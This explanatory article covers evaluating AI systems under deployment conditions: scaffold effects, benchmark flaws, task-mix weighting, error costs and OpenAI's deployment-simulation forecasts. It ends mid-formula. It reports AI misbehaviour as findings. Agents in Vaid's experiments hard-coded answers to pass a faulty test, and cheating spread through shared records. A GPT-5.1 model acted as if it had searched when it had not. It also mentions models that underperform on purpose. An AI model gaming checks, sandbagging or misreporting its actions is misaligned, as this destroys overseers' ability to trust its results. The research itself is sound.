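# Evaluating AI models under conditions matching their deployment

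## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment adds

Developers usually report how good a new AI model is with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked by a fixed rule. A hospital, company or public agency that uses the model needs to know how a whole system built around it will behave with the organisation's own users, tools, workload and supervision. Evaluation under deployment conditions is an attempt to find this out by making the test resemble the use.

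A model's benchmark score may not show how a tool built on it will behave. For example, two tools that help clinicians with questions about drugs might run the same language model. One passes each question straight to the model and returns its first response. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. If a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first tool answers the question as asked, while the second lists the missing facts about the patient and withholds a recommendation until it has them.

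In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer this pair as a thought experiment and add sample conversations with a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Without special instructions, the model urges caution at once. When instructed to clarify first, it asks about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests, learns there are no recent tests, and advises against potassium until there are. The medical advice is much the same in both conversations, so a marker who checked only its correctness could pass both without noticing that the model asked questions first in only one.

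The *model* is the set of trained weights, which both clinical tools share. The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is everything added to the model to make a working system, including prompts, memory, document retrieval, tools and the interface. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for measuring heights. *Operating conditions* are the inputs, users, scaffold, workload, oversight and consequences of error under which a system runs.

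*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a result did not hold. A widely deployed sepsis-warning model from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal validation, then missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients.

*Distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in the test and the inputs in use, is one common reason results don't carry over. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of image classifiers that lose accuracy on newly collected photographs. It also points out that the problem is harder with chatbots. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the job at hand, so evaluators can't be sure from old conversations what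 people will type to a different model.

### Why the model alone does not determine the behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues put the clinical case into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M the model's weights, S the scaffold, and C the context, meaning the users, the kind of task and the oversight. A test that examines only M must give the same result for the two clinical tools, because they have the same M. But the tools behave differently, so no rule for predicting behaviour from the test result can be right about both. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the same data fit two different values of it, and B is non-identifiable from M alone unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant.

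The argument is valid, but it only requires that behaviour differ between one pair of scaffolds. It therefore shows that the inference from model to system can fail, but not how often or how badly. It is also slightly idealised, because nobody tests bare weights, which do nothing without a prompt. A benchmark score is a value of f at one point, with a thin scaffold and an artificial context.

So when does the condition hold? S and C are fixed if the test uses the same ones as the deployment. A hospital that tries out the clarifying tool itself, on its own clinicians' questions and with the usual people checking the output, is measuring B directly. (The result then belongs to that combination. If the vendor rewrites the prompt next month, S has changed.)

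Whether the scaffold can be ignored has to be tested, and the 2026 results vary a great deal. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered information into hierarchies, the choice of scaffold changed average scores by between -0.7 and +0.6 points, while the averages of the nine models spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools many benchmarks, reports that the range of model effects was 5.2 times that of scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the scaffold had a large effect. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34 tasks (68%) under one scaffold and 17 (34%) under another.

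The researchers' choice of scaffolds is probably part of the explanation. The 34-point gap is between a scaffold made for coding and a general-purpose one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three coding scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But a scaffold that barely affects success can still double the cost. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

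*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), the study closest to the clinical case, falls in between. It tested five models under five scaffolds, running each combination three times on 107 medical tasks, such as computing risk scores and finding facts in long patient records. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the particular pairing of model and scaffold for another 12%, and reruns of the same pair for the remaining 18%. On the calculation and record-search tasks, scaffolds differed mostly in whether the agent produced an answer. Answer rates for the same model differed by as much as 54 percentage points between scaffolds, while scores on the questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

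The second 12%, from the pairing of model and scaffold, matters more than its size suggests, because it means a buyer can't measure a scaffold's effect once and add it to any model's score. Vishwarupe and colleagues have direct evidence that the effect differs between models. They ran three models under four system prompts on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders, who did not know which prompt produced which transcript, scored each one from 0 to 2 for *verification support*, meaning features of an output that help its user check whether it is right.

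On questions with missing details, a prompt written to elicit such support raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama 4 Scout had its highest average, 1.25, as a plain chatbot, and averaged 0.50 with the prompt written to elicit support. Each average is based on 12 transcripts, so the Llama result may well be noise, but the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to be noise.

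### Four levels of evidence

If behaviour depends on all three of M, S and C, each piece of evidence should be labelled with the ones it covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence about alignment (roughly, whether an AI system does what people intend and need) into four levels, and the scheme works just as well for evidence about usefulness.

- *Model level*: properties that training gave the weights, for instance through learning from human ratings.
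- *Response level*: the quality of outputs to fixed inputs, such as accuracy on a list of drug questions. Most of the influential benchmarks belong here.
- *Interaction level*: conduct over several turns with a user, where the scaffold becomes a variable. Whether the clinical tool asks about allergies is a question at this level.
- *Deployment level*: the system inside a real workflow, with its policies, its reviewers and its division of responsibility. Does the pharmacist still catch a wrong dose when the tool sounds sure of it?

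They propose a rule that evidence at one level is enough to support claims at that level but gives "only an upper bound" for any level above it. The first part seems right. The second can't be right if it refers to numerical scores, because in their own experiment Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and higher with a better prompt. Scaffolds can repair weaknesses as well as expose them, so it is safer to assume that performance at a higher level could be better or worse than the lower-level evidence suggests.

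*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of inferences, from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from capability to safe deployment. Each inference can fail separately. The paper cites a finding that the maintainers of software projects would decline to merge half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. Those solutions fix the bug as the tests define it, but the inference from capability to usefulness fails because usefulness also depends on whether the maintainers find the code acceptable.

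### What isolated benchmarks do well, and their documented faults

Benchmarks are still useful, and they are cheap enough for developers to run repeatedly while building a model. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan white paper, credits them with making comparison across models consistent and reproducible, and with directing researchers to the hard problems in a field. Average scores can also be very steady. *InfoOrgBench* reports that when one model was run three times with identical settings, its mean score moved by at most 0.4 points, although its score on a single task moved by 5.9 points on average between two runs.

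Comparability is also the best objection to testing everything in deployment. If each one is unique, the field has no common standard for comparing results across deployments. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede much of this. They call response-level benchmarks a useful and often necessary proxy for capability, and they propose standard scaffolds to make tests of interaction comparable too.

The benchmarks people use have faults besides the missing S and C. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine overlapping groups. For someone choosing a system, the most serious is that a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. In one study, an image classifier achieved high accuracy at detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays by spotting chest drains, which doctors insert to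 treat the condition. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

Leaked answers can also distort a benchmark score. In 2023, two researchers gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It regularly solved those published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the older problems and their solutions. Developers seldom report how much a model's training data overlaps with test data. A 2024 study found such reports for only nine of 30 models. Developers can also tune a model to a popular test, or deliberately make it underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

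Benchmarking is also often careless. An analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that four supplied the scripts needed to replicate their results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Other problems include tests so easy that all current models score near the top, a heavy bias towards English text, commercial pressure for good scores, and benchmarks that became standard through citation more than merit. In medicine, a comparison of existing benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI found no benchmarks for the tasks they requested most urgently.

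Later work gives little reason to think that this has changed. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* describes a review of 445 benchmark papers, almost all of which had a weakness in at least one area. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, few if any have been properly checked to confirm that they measure the concept they name. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in one set of agent tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

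Better practice can fix many of these faults. Keeping the test set secret makes leaks less likely, and repeating runs exposes noise. But even a benchmark without these faults would give the two clinical tools the same score if it tested only the model they share.

### Three questions under one word

"Evaluation" can mean finding out which model is better, whether a system is good enough, or how often it will fail. These need different evidence.

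Choosing the better of two models requires only knowing their order, which is the easiest result to carry over from a test to deployment. A scaffold that adds five points to every model doesn't change the order, but one that suits some models more than others can. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this effect on 22 agent benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is the variance due to real differences, divided by that variance plus the variance due to error, so 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves across scaffolds. Where the small number of scaffolds tried was what limited reliability, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.097. A leaderboard that dependably ranks complete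 systems can therefore be nearly useless to a buyer who wants a model for their own scaffold.

A system is good enough for a use if it reaches the level of performance that use requires. When test conditions change, systems can keep their ranking even though their scores change. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) examined a competition in which 20 teams' systems faced a public test and then a private one. In its planning track, the two rankings correlated, but the average score was 11.3 points lower on the private test. A buyer could have used the public scores to choose the best entry with some confidence, but one who needed 80% and saw 85% could easily have bought a system that fell short.

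The frequency of failure is even harder to estimate from a benchmark, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks for difficulty or variety, not to match how often users request them. Small tests can also miss rare failures. A system that fails on 3% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tasks without an error, but at 10,000 requests a day it would fail about 300 times daily. A count of failures also leaves out their severity. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project's code, which a pass-or-fail benchmark would score the same.

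## Describing the operating conditions before testing

A test can resemble a deployment only if someone has first described the operating conditions. Engineers worked out how to write such descriptions long before anyone deployed a language model.

The *operational profile* comes from the field of software reliability, where John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described it in the early 1990s. A profile lists the operations that users perform with a program and the probability of each. Musa built the list in steps, identifying the types of customer, then the types of user, the modes in which the system runs, and finally the individual operations. Testers choose test cases in the same proportions. If 70% of a telephone exchange's work is connecting ordinary calls, 70% of the tests are ordinary calls, and the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate that customers will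 experience. Testers run extra tests on rare operations with serious consequences.

The concept of an *operational design domain* comes from automated driving, where it means the set of conditions in which engineers intend a driving system to work. The definition from SAE International, which writes standards for the vehicle industry, includes limits on geography, environment, time of day and type of road. For example, a company might restrict its robotaxis to mapped city streets and keep them parked when it snows.

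The profile gives frequencies and the design domain gives limits, and an AI system needs both. Take the hospital tool that answers clinicians' questions about drugs. Its testers need to know what share of questions concern interactions and what share concern doses. They also need a list of questions that the hospital doesn't want the tool to answer, say about chemotherapy, and they should put a few of those in the test to see whether the tool passes them to a pharmacist. A specification for the tool might look like this, with invented figures:

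| Condition | Entry in the specification | What the tester does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | 55% interactions, 30% doses, 15% other; no chemotherapy | Runs tasks of every type, plus some chemotherapy questions |
| Input quality | A third of questions omit kidney function; many contain abbreviations | Keeps the original wording and leaves the gaps in |
| Users | Ward doctors and nurses, some in their first week | Recruits or simulates each group |
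| Scaffold and settings | Model version, system prompt, drug database, memory, reasoning limit | Runs the same versions and records them |
| Number of agents | One that answers, one that checks the answer against the patient's record | Runs both together, each with its usual view of the other's work |
| Workload | 400 questions a day, up to 60 in the busiest hour | Sends questions at the peak rate as well as one by one |
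| Human oversight | A pharmacist reviews every dose; nobody reviews the rest | Scores the output before and after review |
| Cost of errors | Missed dangerous interaction: unacceptable. Needless warning: two minutes of a doctor's time | Counts each kind of error separately |

An entry is specific enough if a stranger could build a test from it. "Busy clinicians" is too vague, but "a third of questions omit kidney function" is specific enough because a tester can check whether a third of the test questions also omit it.

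The closest published guide to such a list is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The institute asks evaluators to access the system as its users do, with every filter in place, and to reproduce its memory, including earlier conversations that could influence the next one. Tools in the test should connect and respond as the real ones do, and the test should run in isolation so that it can't affect live systems. These last two requirements conflict a little. For example, a customer-service agent under test can't pay real refunds, so it needs a copy of the refund system, and any difference between the copy and the original makes the test less like the deployment.

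The institute also wants test cases that are representative of the system's purpose and cover every relevant topic and type of failure. A medical documentation system, for instance, should be tested on consultation summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. But a small sample that mirrors real use will contain very few rare cases, and adding more would make it unrepresentative. Testers can resolve this by choosing how many tasks of each type to run separately from how much weight to give that type.

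### Weighting the task mix

A tester can run as many tasks of each type as seems useful, measure the success rate for each type, and then combine the rates in the proportions that the deployment will have:

S = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the success rate on task type i, wᵢ is that type's share of the deployment, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, while model B succeeds on 80% and 70%. In a deployment where 80% of the tasks are short, the scores are:

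- A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82
- B: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78

In a deployment where 40% of the tasks are short, they are:

- A: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66
- B: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74

A leads by four points when most tasks are short but trails by eight when most are long, even though the models are the same. A leaderboard that shows only a single average will therefore mislead one of these two buyers.

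The models tie when short tasks make up two-thirds of the total, so buyers need a careful estimate of the mix only if their range of guesses includes that point. A buyer who guesses that 75% to 90% of tasks are short can choose A without further research. If the guess ranges from 50% to 80%, it is worth counting the tasks. If one model were ahead on both types of task, it would stay ahead whatever the mix.

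The shares also depend on whether tasks are counted or weighted by how long they would take a person. In a hypothetical log of 100 tasks, 80 would take a person 15 minutes each and 20 would take four hours each. Short tasks make up 80% of the log by count but only 20% by working time (20 hours out of 100), and with that weighting B beats A by 72 to 58. Counting makes sense if a customer is waiting for an answer to each task, and weighting by hours makes sense if the buyer wants to know how much labour the system could take over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an Anthropic index that weights tasks by human working time. By that measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

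A type of task that is missing from the test effectively has zero weight. A benchmark of only short tasks would put A ten points ahead for every buyer, including those for whom A is the worse choice. If the missing types make up a share m of real use and the system scores T on everything else, its true score lies between (1 − m)T and (1 − m)T + m. So a system that scores 90% on a test covering 70% of the work could score anywhere from 63% to 93% on all of it.

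In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP or official lists of occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers 11 domains, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. That may well be sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but an insurer that wants help with claims would have to build its own test.

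Rare types are a problem too, because a large weight magnifies the noise in a small sample. Suppose a 100-task test contains 95 short tasks and five long ones, and the buyer's work is 60% long. Each long task in the test then moves the weighted score by 12 points. The standard error of the score is the square root of Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of tasks of type i. For model A it comes to about 13 points, far more than the eight points that separate the two models. With 50 tasks of each type it falls to about 4.6 points, at no extra cost in tasks. (Reweighting alone can't rescue a test with five long tasks, since it changes how much they count and not how much they reveal.)

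### How much success varies between types of task

Real spreads can be larger than the 40 points in the example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents are changing the company's own research, estimates how often agents finish, without human intervention, the work researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

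At those rates, a team whose delegated work was 90% monitoring and 10% serving code would see 74% of it succeed. A team with the opposite mix would see 30%, even though both could truthfully say that they use the same agents for AI research.

Such a figure is also easy to apply beyond the task it came from. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as trouble with "core software engineering", a much wider category than serving code. A hospital or bank that writes neither kind of code can't infer its own success rate from either number. It can only learn that it should measure its task types separately.

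The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures had been 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents.

Musa's method is difficult to apply to AI systems because people give a system different work once they learn what it can do, whereas callers don't dial different numbers because the exchange got better at connecting calls. If a system consistently succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of other tasks, a team that increased monitoring from 20% to 60% of its delegated tasks would see overall success rise from 36% to 57%. A specification therefore needs a date, and someone should count the tasks again after a big change of model.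 For a system already in use, the counts can come from its logs, which testers can also replay to a new model. For a new system, they have to come from interviews or a small pilot, and the buyer can use the tie point between the candidate models to judge whether a rough estimate is enough.

### Input quality

Test designers like clean inputs, partly because they are easier to mark, but such inputs can give misleading results. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that uses spatial sound to let blind children know who is around them. The developers combined an established model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition algorithm that had earlier achieved more than 90% accuracy. On a realistic dataset, in which people weren't always facing the camera, the whole system recognised 10% of the people.

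Two things changed between those figures. The images were harder, and the face recogniser now depended on another model's output. Microsoft's account doesn't separate their effects. Either way, a buyer's specification has to describe the inputs as they reach the system, and the test has to run the whole system.

A chatbot's input quality depends mostly on how people write. The Singapore institute recommends that testers vary the format of prompts, include requests that users imply without stating, and represent both ordinary and malicious users. Testers can compare invented prompts with real user logs and ask people who know the field to check them. If the hospital's nurses write "K+ ok w/ lisinopril?", a test full of grammatical paragraphs doesn't match their inputs, even if it covers the right topic.

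### The number of agents and what they see of each other

Many systems now run several agents that read and build on one another's work. Testing one agent alone can miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents to study *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

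Each agent received a programming problem and a visible file of tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and told them to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report it. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking the rules, for instance by writing code that checked for that test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

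When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

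Some of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that is easy to cheat on would lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents that read it. To control for this, Vaid planted the record in later experiments. When the planted record contained no accepted cheat, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 96% when it contained one. The effect is smaller than the earlier difference between 4% and 94%, but still very large.

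Vaid traced the difference between the 44% cheating rate and the 7% rate for agents working alone to a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and no such sentence. Team size made almost no difference. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and two of 159 in teams of 256 did.

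"Number of agents" is a slightly misleading name for this part of the specification, because a tester also needs to know what each agent can see of the others' work and how the system labels that work. For the hospital, the tester would record whether the answering agent sees its past answers marked as approved, and which check approved them.

Having a second agent review the work doesn't necessarily prevent cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

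The effect also varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. As with scaffolds, a buyer can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

The 94% figure is not a forecast for ordinary deployments, because every task was a programming problem that no honest code could fully pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect could also disappear when the problem changed. In networks of 256 agents where honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiments do show that testing an agent alone can lead to wrong conclusions about a team, which is a sufficient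 reason to test the team itself.

### Who decides what counts as success

A benchmark's scoring rule substitutes for the judgement of the people who will accept or reject the work. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software issues, uses automatic tests to score solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how well those tests replace that judgement in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They decided whether to merge each patch (add it to the project) or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

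Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

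Dividing by 68% assumes that strict or inconsistent reviewing lowers the acceptance rates of human and AI patches by the same proportion, which is reasonable but hard to check. The adjusted rate estimates patch quality, so a company that wants to know how many patches its own reviewers will accept should look at the unadjusted rate.

The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. GPT-5 was about level with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the automatic tests, with 61 passing patches against 60 and 63, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. A team that cares about readable code could not have seen this difference in the benchmark results.

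METR cautions that the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and that better prompts might fix many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point figure may not describe current models. A buyer can still reuse the procedure by having the real judges blindly mark a sample that includes some work known to be good, then comparing their verdicts with the automatic score.

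Automatic tests can be too lenient because they check too little. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of a coding benchmark, human reviewers picked low-coverage tests as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a pipeline built on AI agents did so for 4.1%. An AI system used to audit the marking will probably miss some of the problems.

The standard of success also depends on the amount of human help. OpenAI's estimates count work that agents finish without intervention. Anthropic's index, according to The Rundown AI, counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. An agent that does 90% of a job and needs a person for the rest could fail by OpenAI's standard and pass by Anthropic's. Both standards are valid, but a buyer should use the one that matches the supervision they plan to provide.

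Jabbour and colleagues distinguish workflows in which an AI output is one piece of evidence among many from those in which it is a draft decision that a person confirms. A wrong dose is more dangerous in a draft that a pharmacist skims than among evidence that the pharmacist has to weigh. The researchers suggest looking beyond diagnostic accuracy to what happens to patients, such as whether they return to hospital.

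### Putting a cost on each kind of error

If the specification gives each kind of error a cost, the tester can work out the expected cost per task:

C = Σ wᵢ Σ qᵢⱼ cⱼ

The inner sum runs over the kinds of error, with qᵢⱼ the probability of error j on task type i and cⱼ its cost.

Suppose a customer-service agent can fail by handing a request to a human needlessly, which costs $5, or by paying a refund it shouldn't, which costs $100. One system makes four needless handovers and one wrong refund per 100 requests, so its errors cost $120. A second system makes eight needless handovers per 100 requests but only one wrong refund per 500, so it is the better buy even though it fails more often, because its errors cost only $60 per 100 requests.

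The harm each kind of error does is seldom known in advance. Microsoft's team learned it, in effect, by watching how errors affected the people wearing the glasses. A missed identification often did little harm, because the wearer got feedback about where the other person's face was and could look up to correct the view. But users were very confused when the glasses named someone who had already left. Of the ten metrics the team used, it found two the most valuable, and per-frame accuracy captures neither. One was the time between a person appearing in view and the user hearing the name, because the child wearing the glasses wants the chance to say hello first. The other was the number of false identifications that lasted three or more video frames in a row, because the system corrected briefer ones by itself.

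The same reasoning applies when choosing statistics for text systems. The Singapore institute gives the example of a hiring tool, where evaluators might favour *recall*, the share of deserving candidates that the tool finds, because a missed candidate never gets a second look. For content moderation, they might care more about *precision*, the share of flagged posts that break the rules.

Some errors shouldn't be assigned a dollar value. If the hospital's calculation counts a missed dangerous interaction as a $50,000 loss, enough saved minutes elsewhere will outweigh it, and few hospitals would accept that trade. The institute advises evaluators to list such failures separately, and to fix and retest the system whenever one occurs, however good the average result. The retest needs new cases as well as the old ones, because a developer can fix the exact question that failed without fixing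 similar ones.

For everything else, the institute suggests comparative thresholds, such as the previous version of the system or a person doing the same job. The hospital could have pharmacists answer a sample of the test questions under the same time pressure, and require the tool's errors to cause no more harm than theirs. It should set the threshold before anyone sees the scores, since a team that already has a favourite model will be tempted to choose a threshold that the model just passes.

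## Replaying recorded use and simulating tools and users

An organisation that already runs an AI system has logs that record the system's operating conditions. In *deployment simulation*, testers give a new model the openings of real conversations and measure what it does next. The hospital with the drug tool could give a new model last month's questions from its nurses, with the abbreviations and missing details left as they were, and see how it answers.

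The main evidence for the method comes from OpenAI, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Ordinary safety tests and other benchmarks can't supply such forecasts directly, because their prompts don't reflect what users usually ask.

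### The five steps

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. OpenAI uses an automated audit for this.
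4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the openings are a random sample, they contain tasks in the right proportions without anyone having to estimate them. Freezing the graders also matters because, if someone rewrote their instructions after release, a difference between forecast and outcome could come from the grader rather than the model.

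The simulation stops after one reply, so it can miss faults that build up over a long exchange. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The openings also contain the old model's replies, so the new model sometimes has to continue a conversation that would have gone differently if it had written those replies itself.

### What the forecasts got right

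The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment and help with violence to inventing the results of tool calls. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI learn from their data, and they left out business customers, temporary chats and anything with an attached file, so the forecasts apply to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

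A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which faults will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

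Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concern extremism. The prompts drew no extremist output from any of the models, so they predicted no change, while the real rate rose or fell each time. These misses are still failures, since a test that never triggers a fault can't detect a change in how often it occurs. But without them, the challenging prompts are right in seven of ten cases and the other method in nine, which is a better guide to how the methods compare when both have something to measure.

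The forecasts of actual rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Half of the forecasts had smaller errors.

The audit in step 3 had one real fault to find, the "calculator hacking" introduced by GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit detected the fault, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. But the fault was fairly common, and one success is little evidence of how many rarer faults the audit would miss.

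### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that every fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a fault probability p, and the fault then turns up in K of N replies, the score is

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

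and lower is better. A forecast close to zero does very badly if the fault then appears often. Deployment simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast.

Calculator hacking accounts for most of the shortfall. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a large drop, whereas the rate tripled. Without this category, the two methods perform almost equally well. In the other categories, the simulation had one large success and one large failure, which nearly cancel. It predicted a jump in lying about tools (198 forecast, 207 observed, 65 before) but badly underestimated fabricated facts (127 forecast, 322 observed, 268 before).

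The researchers point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. That is reasonable as a diagnosis, but a developer can't use it before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change that much. Trusting the simulation only when it predicts a large change isn't safe either, because it predicted one for calculator hacking and got the direction wrong.

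The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release, and they didn't beat the no-change forecast either. The simulation gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmed because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

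### Unfaithful environments and changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. The researchers separated these causes with one extra simulation. Let F be the forecast, made by giving GPT-5.4 the openings of GPT-5.2 conversations, and R the real rate. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 replies, in the same test environment, to openings from its own later conversations. Then

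F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

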